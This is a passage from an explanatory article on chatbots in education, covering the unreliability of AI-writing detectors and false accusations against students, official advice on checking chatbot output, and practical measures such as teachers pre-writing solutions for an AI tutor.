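Suppose that chatbots wrote 20% of the essays in a class, and that ChatGPT labels 70% of all essays as chatbot-written, regardless of who wrote them. The ratio of its rates for chatbot and student essays is 0.7/0.7, or 1, so the odds that a labeled essay came from a chatbot stay at 1 to 4. Four out of five accused students would be innocent, the same share as if the teacher had picked students at random.

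Dedicated detectors do better than this because they are trained on both human and AI writing, but they make errors too. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of about 61% of essays by non-native speakers of English, who tend to use simpler and more predictable wording. Newer detectors are more accurate. Contractor and Reyes used one that flagged 6.6% of the text written by students who were not allowed to use AI. Some of those students may have broken the rule, so the flags were not necessarily all errors, but a teacher could not tell from the detector's results which ones were.

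### Advice on checking

Official advice mostly tells users to check the output, with less guidance on how a beginner can do so. A guide to ChatGPT that UNESCO, the United Nations' education agency, published for universities in 2023 includes a flowchart on when it is safe to use. According to the flowchart, if the truth of the output matters, users should have the expertise to verify it and be willing to take responsibility for any errors they miss. This is sensible for a lecturer preparing a handout, but taken literally, it would rule out asking a chatbot about anything one is trying to learn, which is where the trials found the gains.

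England's Department for Education tells schools that whoever produces a document remains professionally responsible for its content, whatever tools they used. Some universities have acted against unreliable accusations of AI use. Vanderbilt University switched off a widely used AI detector in August 2023. The university had submitted 75,000 papers to it the year before, and noted that even the 1% false-positive rate claimed by the detector's maker would have meant about 750 were wrongly flagged.

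In medical education, Heydari and Alavi recommend human oversight, changes to assessment and lessons in judging AI output. Little evidence supports such advice. Their review, which covers work up to July 2026, found only five studies that tested models or remedies, alongside 16 reviews and opinion pieces. Only one of the five concerned support for learning, and it involved no learners.

The experiments point to more specific measures. Li suggests withholding chatbots while students first learn a concept and introducing them later, for example for revision, when students know enough to notice a contradiction. Schools can also have teachers do the checking instead of students. In the Turkish trial, teachers wrote solutions to 57 problems once, and the tutor could then use them with every class. This takes far less work than having each student verify each answer, and the teachers knew the mathematics.
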